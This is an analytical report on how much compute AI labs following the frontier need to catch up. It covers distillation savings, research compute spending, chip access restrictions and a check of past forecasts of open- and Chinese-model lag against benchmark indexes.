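DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. A tenfold saving in that time would imply a catch-up rate of about 600-fold a year, far above Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than four months of progress.

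The estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning training. Most of R1's compute likewise went into pre-training its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The tenfold ratio therefore mainly compares two base models, and OpenAI released GPT-4o seven months before DeepSeek released V3. The guess for o1 could also be far off. If o1 took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the ratio would be less than 4.

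R1 also arrived at a favourable moment. Thezvi points out that developers had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning, so a lab could still do that stage cheaply. A developer copying a current reasoning model has to copy a much larger stage. (The saving looked even bigger at the time because many people compared the cost of V3's final run with the whole budgets of American labs.)

### Inventing and copying methods

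In "Keeping up with the GPTs", Epoch AI asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. It considers three approaches that might help the smaller lab more than its rivals: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' models.

A shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed a more compact form of attention and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. A small lab may also be more willing than a frontier lab to try an untested design, because a frontier lab's runs are many times larger and it loses more when one fails.

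Epoch AI nonetheless thinks the larger labs are more likely to find new methods first, partly because they can afford to test ideas at scale. Higher pay also attracts researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, although Epoch AI concedes that inventing them may not have required much.

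Resources per researcher may differ more than the salaries suggest. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot's researchers as shocked when its writer joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines.

Copying a method is quicker than inventing it. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it with few public details. Epoch AI estimates that the team's model, RoseTTAFold, took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half as much as AlphaFold 2, but it scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Reasoning models spread even faster. Several labs had their own within months of o1, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

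A developer that knows a method still has to train a model with it. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so if the training run takes three months, the leaders' effective compute roughly doubles in that time.

Leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their designs. K3 uses compressed attention taken from DeepSeek and a refined version of DeepSeek's method for spreading work across the parts of a model. Another developer has since adopted Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces most of the ordinary attention layers in K3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, it raised MMLU-Pro scores by five points over an earlier design. The developer still had to run those experiments, but it could start with a promising candidate instead of searching for one, and a frontier lab could do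 the same.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold disadvantage. It cites economic research in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology increased a company's market value by 2% to 3%. That effect is modest, but it was measured in market value, which is very different from training compute.

### What distillation saved

Training on a stronger model's outputs is the most promising of the three approaches, because the leader has no stronger outside model to copy. Epoch AI's evidence includes DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into four Qwen2.5 models. The compute figures in the table assume that Alibaba trained each of these models on the same 18 trillion tokens as its 72-billion-parameter model.

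| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
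| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student took about as much pre-training compute as its teacher and scored lower on all three tests. Distillation did save compute relative to pre-training alone, because a Qwen model of that size would have needed much more pre-training to reach the same scores. But a developer that also had to pre-train the student would have saved no compute compared with R1.

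Smaller students saved compute, but how much accuracy they lost depended on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model took less than a quarter of the teacher's pre-training compute and lost only 4.5 points on MATH and 22 points on GPQA Diamond. The smallest model still scored 84% on MATH, but it scored only nine points above random guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has four choices per question.

The distillation step takes very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. One pass through them takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, around 0.02% of its pre-training compute. Almost all of the compute behind a distilled model goes into the base model and the teacher.

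There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. These two reductions are hard to combine because one is in tokens and the other is in parameters.

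Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving, but probably not a tenfold one, on cases like these. It would also be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Both judgements seem reasonable, given how much the smaller Qwen students lost outside mathematics.

A several-fold saving can still shorten a lag considerably. Suppose frontier compute grows fivefold a year, and better methods other than distillation cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then trail by about ten months. If distillation gave the follower a fourfold saving that the leader didn't share, its disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold and its lag to about four months. The follower would look much closer to the frontier without having any more compute, and its lag would return to ten months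 if it lost access to the models it distills from.

It is hard to tell how much of K3's progress came from distillation. Thezvi thinks Claude's outputs clearly contributed but were clearly nowhere near the whole explanation. Angelopoulos of Arena told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3's result on a computational biology benchmark supports them. K3 did better than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, while Claude Fable 5 refused most of the requests, so Moonshot probably couldn't have obtained much of that ability from Fable.

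Moonshot also did a great deal of its own reinforcement learning. It trained nine specialist models, covering three areas of work at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one. It created a total of 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated environments where a model attempts tasks, for training and evaluation. Epoch AI cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that strong reasoning across many environments usually needs this kind of trial and error. If so, an entrant that distils from a leader will still have to build environments and pay for the compute to use them.

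### Experiments and failed runs

Final-run figures leave out most of what a developer spends on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each company's released models and converted it into dollars:

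cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per GPU-hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
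| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

The same method gives a rough estimate of Moonshot's costs. With H800 chips at 25% utilisation and $2.25 an hour, K2's final run would have cost about $8 million. K3's would have cost about $25 million if Moonshot used the same number of tokens as for K2, or $48 million if it used 30.5 trillion tokens. A company that spent $25 million on final runs in a year would spend about $110 million on research compute at MiniMax's ratio, or $200 million at Z.ai's.

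If followers can skip experiments by learning from the leaders, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share than OpenAI, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share depends on its Hailuo video models. Without their training runs it would be about 12%, though this figure is too low because the total still includes the Hailuo experiments. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say.

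These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably higher because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs make experiments use chips less efficiently. If Z.ai's final runs achieved twice the utilisation of its other work, they would account for about 22% of its research FLOP. But its disclosed spending covers only computing services bought from other companies, not its own hardware, so the final runs' true share of its research costs could be lower than 12.3%.

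An entrant's budget should include its own experiments but not all of the leader's, because an entrant that knows what worked can skip some of them. For a regulator whose rule applies to training runs above a certain size, the relevant figure is the size of the final run, because a developer can spread its experiments over many runs below the limit.

### The teacher's training

If an entrant can use a rival's model as a teacher, it pays only for the outputs, so a forecast of its own spending should leave out the compute used to train that model. The forecast should include that compute when a lab trains its own teachers, at least if the lab would not have trained them otherwise. On that condition, the compute counted for OpenAI's mini models should include the training of its large models, and the compute counted for K3 should include the training of Moonshot's nine specialists.

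The low cost of copying existing models doesn't indicate how much it will cost to develop a capability that no model has yet, because there is no model to copy it from.

### Running compute

A developer can also reach a score with less training by letting the model work longer on each task. Moonshot obtained all its K3 results at maximum reasoning effort, according to the launch announcement (Kimi, 2026). Thezvi believes this usually means K3 uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests.

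K3's running cost relative to its rivals varies by task. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, K3 matched the leaders at half the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol. On an extended set of Connections word puzzles, it came third and cost more to run than Fable 5. These costs are based on list prices, which also reflect profit margins, so they are only a rough measure of the compute used to run the models.

For a widely used model, running compute soon exceeds training compute. Processing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the two are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as its developer trained it on. For K2, that is about 46 trillion tokens. A model that uses four times as many tokens per task reaches that point after a quarter as many tasks.

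A forecast of what it takes to compete for customers should therefore include running costs. A forecast of training compute alone should compare models at similar levels of effort, because otherwise some of the apparent saving in training is offset by higher running costs for the user.

Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The amount of compute Amazon used for training cannot be inferred from this low running cost, and the cost comparison is not for equal performance.

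### Access to teachers and chips

Past savings from distillation depended on leading labs selling access to their best models. Epoch AI notes that those labs could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Some distillation techniques are also unavailable to outsiders. Meta, for example, trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still in training, and the smaller models learned from it throughout their own training. A rival buying finished answers gets far less data. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is a lot for post-training but less than 1% of the tokens Moonshot used to pre-train K2.

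If every closed lab cut off access, an entrant could still learn from open-weight models. Anyone can download K3, for example, and use it as a teacher. But K3 was itself months behind the frontier, and the entrant would probably need more compute or better methods of its own to surpass it.

Access to chips is a separate constraint, and it affects Chinese developers most. They had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major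 releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas.

A delay like that would lengthen the average lag even if each new model was as close to the frontier on its release day as before. When a lab releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average. Releasing every twelve months raises that average age to six months, which adds three months to the lag. In practice the models would probably be weaker too, because Moonshot would have less compute for experiments.

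Serving customers takes chips that a lab could otherwise use for training. Interconnects observes that Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones but can devote a larger share of it to training, because people in China began using AI later. A successful model reduces that advantage. Demand for Moonshot's K3 was so high in its first days that the company paused new subscriptions.

Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs might get around some of the limits by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud, and that China's own chip production could catch up in the longer run. The new licensing rule makes renting harder. An American or European entrant faces neither restriction, but it has to compete for chips with companies spending tens of billions of dollars on single data centres. Moonshot's spending on K3 is therefore a better guide to what a well-run lab with good teacher models and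 rented Nvidia chips could do in mid-2026 than to what the next entrant will need.

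## How forecasts from past trends have performed

Every estimate of how much compute the next entrant will need extends a past trend, such as a catch-up rate, a lag or a narrowing gap. Some of these trends are old enough to check against what happened next.

A curve can fit past models closely and still predict new ones badly, because the forecaster chose it after seeing the data. In a fair test, the forecaster fits the trend to models released before a cutoff date and uses it to predict later ones. The trend is worth using only if its errors are smaller than those of a simple baseline, such as assuming that the lag stays the same.

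The forecaster also has to choose the index version and the compute database in advance, because someone who can choose them afterwards can make many forecasts look right. Artificial Analysis used at least four versions of its index in 2026, and wrong compute figures for two small models once pushed Scher's estimate of the catch-up rate to about 200.

### Predicting scores from compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes a large test of this kind on open-weight models. For each amount of pre-training compute, the researchers estimated the score that 98% of finished models do not exceed. This is close to the best attainable score, but a single freak result can't determine it. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

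attainable score = floor + height / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ compute)))

They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the next three lasting one quarter each. They fitted the curve to the scores in each period and used it to predict the scores in the next. If the curve is right, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. The table shows how far the actual share was from 98%, averaged over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods.

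| Method | Error in the period used for fitting | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| One constant score, ignoring compute | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| S-shaped curve | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

Knowing a model's compute therefore improved the predictions. The S-shaped curve had a 21% smaller error than the constant on another measure, which also counts how far scores fall from the curve. The researchers tested only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so these results don't show how well the curve predicts larger runs.

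On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the error stayed within two points. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where too many new models beat the old limit. The researchers then tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and published the results as a dataset called Proteus-2k. The old limits mostly held again, except in mathematics, where the limit rose mainly for models with the most compute and hardly moved for those with little.

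Taken at face value, a stable limit means the compute needed for a given score barely fell, which conflicts with a catch-up rate of 3 or 10. The short periods explain part of the conflict, because even at a rate of 10, the compute needed falls only 1.8-fold in a quarter, which this test could easily miss. But the limits also held for models released up to a year after the leaderboard closed.

The leaderboard's testing method may explain the rest. The estimated limit on GPQA scores at 10²⁴ FLOP is 42%, but a Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same questions. The leaderboard's scores therefore seem to leave out much of the improvement from reasoning training, and its stable limits are poor evidence about current reasoning models.

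Owen (2024) found that extrapolating benchmark trends to ten times more compute gave an average error of about 6 percentage points on a combined set of tasks and 18 points on individual tasks. Ruan and colleagues (2024) derived scaling trends from many families of public models instead of training their own. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on past models and then forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The best score early that year was 80.9%, about six points below the forecast.

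All of these studies predict scores. Predicting an entrant's compute means working backward from a score to the compute needed to reach it. This magnifies errors wherever scores rise little with added compute, as happens near a test's ceiling.

### A gap that closed and reopened

In July 2026, Mozilla announced that the performance gap between open and closed models had narrowed to 3%, but the longer series in its report shows that the gap had previously been smaller. According to Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, closed models' lead fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 points in August 2024 and close to zero in February 2025, then grew to 3.3 points.

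Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 had drawn a straight line from the 8.04-point gap of January 2024 to zero that month, then extended it another 13 months to March 2026. The forecast would have put open models eight points ahead. Closed models were actually 3.3 points ahead, so the forecast would have been wrong by about 11 points. Assuming that the gap would stay at zero would have given an error of 3.3 points. A more cautious forecast, in which the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it, would have done no better than that assumption.

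Mozilla's figures closely match those in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and GLM-5, the best open-weight model, had 1,454. The 49-point lead is 3.3% of the higher rating.

This percentage means little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 2% without changing the models. The standard chess formula gives a more useful figure, implying that people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time, compared with 73% for the 174-point lead of May 2023 and 51% for the 7-point lead of August 2024.

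The low point in February 2025 is also uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* gives a gap of 1.70% for that month in the 2025 edition, while the 2026 edition puts DeepSeek-R1 0.4% behind the best American model. Starting from 1.70%, the straight line would have been wrong by about eight points and the baseline by less than two, so the baseline is more accurate with either figure.

Stanford HAI attributes the gap's reopening to new closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had released o1-preview five months before the gap's low point, so a forecaster could have known that reasoning models might change the trend, but not from the past gaps alone.

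Other measures differ on whether the lag then grew or shrank. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open-weight models at three months and 7 ECI points. By May 2026, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated it at four months and 8 points in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. But the lag shortened on UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, which Clark summarised in July.

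### Forecasts of a crossover

Whether a forecast shows followers overtaking the leaders can depend on the index used. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends of the best Chinese and American models, and the Chinese models were projected to move ahead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on ECI.

We should expect some convergence on the Artificial Analysis index because it has a ceiling, unlike the ECI. But the ceiling doesn't fully explain the convergence, since scaling01 converted the scores to log-odds and still found that Moonshot and Z.ai had improved faster at their peak than the American labs. The content of the index probably matters too, because 58% of its weight came from agentic work and short coding problems, which developers can train for directly. There may also be some selection bias, since Moonshot and Z.ai were the fastest-improving Chinese labs.

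Artificial Analysis has since replaced that version of the index, so nobody will be able to check the late-2027 crossover properly unless someone keeps running the old tests on new models.

The ECI forecasts are easier to check. They give dates for reaching 161, scaling01's estimate of the score of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Who reaches 161 | Central date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 – 22 February 2027 |
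| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 – 21 April 2027 |
| Best Chinese model | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 – 18 June 2027 |

These forecasts can't all be right. If Moonshot reaches 161 on 23 December, the best Chinese model will have reached it by then too, eleven weeks before the central date forecast for the best Chinese model and just outside that forecast's interval. The forecasts differ because they use separate trend lines, one fitted to Moonshot and one to China as a whole.

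None of the central dates had passed by early December. In Epoch AI's scores up to early August, the highest-scoring Chinese models were Kimi K3 at 157.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the natural model to test the earliest date against.

The scale has also changed since scaling01 made the forecasts. Claude Fable 5 scored 160 then, and Epoch AI later listed it at 162.5. If Mythos Preview's score rose by the same amount, Moonshot would need about two more months to match it at scaling01's calculated rate of 13.8 points a year. Anyone judging these forecasts has to decide whether Moonshot must reach a score of 161 or match Mythos Preview's ability.

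One smaller prediction is already settled. Before Kimi K3 had an ECI score, scaling01 used the model's Artificial Analysis score to estimate that its ECI score would be 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. A later calculation from the first few benchmark results gave 155.5. Epoch AI then reported a score of 157.3, which was closer to the first estimate but within both intervals. The two indexes may therefore give fairly consistent results for a single model even when their trend lines lead to opposite forecasts.

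### How well a constant lag predicts

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If the lag were constant, each new Chinese record would equal the best American score from seven months earlier. The table applies this rule to every Chinese record on Epoch AI's index from January to July 2026.

| Model | Release | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI | Difference |
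|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 147.5 | 148.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 150.0 | 149.4 | −0.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.0 | 150.9 | +0.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 150.0 | 151.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 150.3 | 153.6 | +3.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 155.1 | 157.3 | +2.3 |

The average error is 1.5 points, and five of the six predictions fall within the 90% interval for the actual score. This check is retrospective and uses scores that Epoch AI has since updated, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different numbers. Still, a more elaborate trend would have to be quite accurate to improve on this simple rule.

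The last two models did noticeably better than predicted, which may mean the lag has shortened to five or six months. But a follower is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a record-setting model, so testing only on those days tends to make the lag look short.

The constant lag and scaling01's national trend line now give different forecasts. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on 23 April 2026, so with a seven-month lag, a Chinese model would match it around 23 November. The trend line doesn't even reach 161 until March. A score of about 162 for Kimi K3.1 Pro would favour the constant lag, while a score well below 161 would favour the trend line.

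### Does catch-up time halve in each era?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models. They divided that history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. For each era, they combined the scores on a few benchmarks that were important at the time and set the era's best result at 100. They then measured how long open models took to match an early closed model of that era, and concluded that the time halves with each era.

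In the early scaling era, the closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 75.7, while Llama 2 70B, an open model, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1-405B was the first open model to close the gap, in July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo became available. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

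Three eras are a very small sample for inferring a law, and the pattern also depends on which models one compares. Cloutier and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5, seven and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If the series started with that pair instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lag would rise slightly between the first two eras, from 7.5 months to 8.5, rather than fall.

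The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. The table compares their results with how long an open model took to reach the same closed model's ECI.

| Closed model | Months to match in the era study | Months to match on ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 5 (Llama 2 70B) |
| o1-preview | 8.5 (DeepSeek-R1, May 2025) | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (Kimi K2.6) | 4.4 (GLM-5.1) |
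| GPT-5.2 | 6 (GLM-5.2) | 7.1 (Kimi K3) |

On ECI, the time to match does not halve. The first row is the least certain, because Epoch AI's scores for Llama 2 70B and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo are almost equal and have wide intervals. But the result is similar for the stronger November 2023 version, which the open model Mixtral 8x22B passed about five months after OpenAI released it.

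More frequent releases could also shorten the measured catch-up times. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading closed labs released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Open models took about 2.4 of these release intervals to catch up in the first era, 2.2 in the second and between 2.9 and 3.7 in the third, so by this measure they have not been catching up any faster.

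As precautions, Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, chose newer benchmarks to limit memorisation, and considered whether longer safety testing had delayed recent closed models. They also acknowledge that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, even though they prefer Fable 5 for daily work. If K3 is already ahead on that score, the score is of little use for forecasting when K3 will catch up in other respects.

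**A single index for every date.** Another approach is to test models from every period on the same version of one index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this with version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and calculates

lag = open model's release date − date a closed model first reached its score

This keeps the test constant, but version 4.1 is so hard that models from 2023 all score near the bottom, where their order is noisy. A trend in lags that starts in 2023 would therefore be unreliable at the start. The result still depends on the index. This method gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 3.4 months, but the same formula applied to ECI gives 6.9 months.

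Comparing results across versions is worse. Kimi K2.6 was three points behind the leaders on version 4.0 in April, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. Kimi K3 was also three points behind in July, but on version 4.1. A forecast that the gap would stay the same would appear exactly right, even though the gap between Moonshot's newest model and the American frontier fell from 7.6 points to 5.2 on ECI over the same three months.

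### A dated prediction about compute

Scher made one of the few forecasts that concern compute directly. His baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. He predicted the least training compute that any model scoring at least 65 would have used by 29 September 2026, a year after DeepSeek's release. Shah gave a rival estimate.

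| Forecaster | Central estimate (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² – 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² – 10²⁴ |

The forecast's date has passed, but the index has changed since the forecast was made. Scher used an average of ten benchmarks, whereas Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a different set of nine evaluations on Kimi K3 in July. If the forecast's score is applied literally to the new index, it is higher than the 60 scored by Claude Fable 5, the best model of July 2026.

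A rough substitute is to look for a small model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on ECI. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has a score of 145.03, compared with 144.99 for DeepSeek's model. As its name indicates, it uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the similar Qwen3-30B-A3B, the run took

6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP

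That would be about a sixth of DeepSeek's compute after only six and a half months. It is above both central estimates but within both intervals. Scher's central estimate would be right if Alibaba had used only about 11 trillion tokens, and Shah's if it had used about 17 trillion. Another model might have reached the same level with less compute by the end of September, so 6.5 × 10²³ is at best an upper limit on the compute needed.

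This check can't settle the original forecast. The token count is an assumption, the intervals for both ECI scores are several points wide, and ECI measures a different mix of abilities from the index Scher used. Settling the forecast would require running the ten old benchmarks on the small models released by the deadline and obtaining reliable compute figures for those models.

Even then, the result might not show which forecaster was right. Their central estimates differ by a factor of only 1.6, while Scher's interval covers a factor of 100 and Shah's a factor of about 17. If the result falls inside both intervals, Shah deserves more credit for the narrower one, but it would provide little evidence about whether the catch-up rate is nearer to 13 or 20.

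Forecasts would hold up better when an index changes if they named a model to beat instead of a target score. "The cheapest model that outperforms DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp" still makes sense after an update if someone tests both models on the new version. The answer could still depend on which tasks the index includes.

### Testing the inference directly

None of these studies tests whether a narrow score gap at one date predicts that later entrants will need less compute. Researchers could test this by comparing two models. The baseline uses only the time since another developer first reached the target:

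log(entrant's compute) = log(first developer's compute) − years elapsed × log(catch-up rate)

The alternative adds the score gap:

log(entrant's compute) = baseline + c × earlier score gap

Researchers would fit two models, one with the benchmark gap and one without, to developers that reached their targets before a cutoff date. They would then use each model to predict the compute used by developers that reached their targets later. The gap is useful for forecasting only if including it makes these predictions more accurate. Researchers would need to run the test with the gap in percentage points and again in log-odds, since the two measures can behave very differently near a benchmark's maximum score.

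Researchers would have to measure the benchmark gap before the entrant's training run began, because the entrant's compute would influence any gap measured afterward. They would also have to control for how much compute the entrant was already using. They should include developers that tried to reach a target and failed, because counting only successes would make the compute needed to catch up look too low. Entrants that distilled from a stronger model would need a separate estimate, since access to that model could reduce both the gap and the compute.

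A narrow benchmark gap could point to either lower or higher compute needs for later developers, because a gap can be narrow when good methods have spread or when followers have been spending heavily. DeepSeek-R1 almost closed the gap on Arena in early 2025 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K3, which came within a few points of the frontier 18 months later, probably took between 2.4 and 7 times as much. R1's near-zero gap was therefore no sign that the next challenger could manage with less compute than R1. Because the frontier had moved in the meantime, this comparison doesn't show how much compute it would take to reach R1's level today.

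A convincing test would need many more cases. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within a single developer's models. If entrants vary that much, researchers would need about 70 independent entrants with narrow gaps and 70 with wide ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in compute. About 13 in each group would be enough for a fivefold difference. Scher's main dataset contains only 80 models, many from the same few developers, so for now researchers could detect only a large effect.
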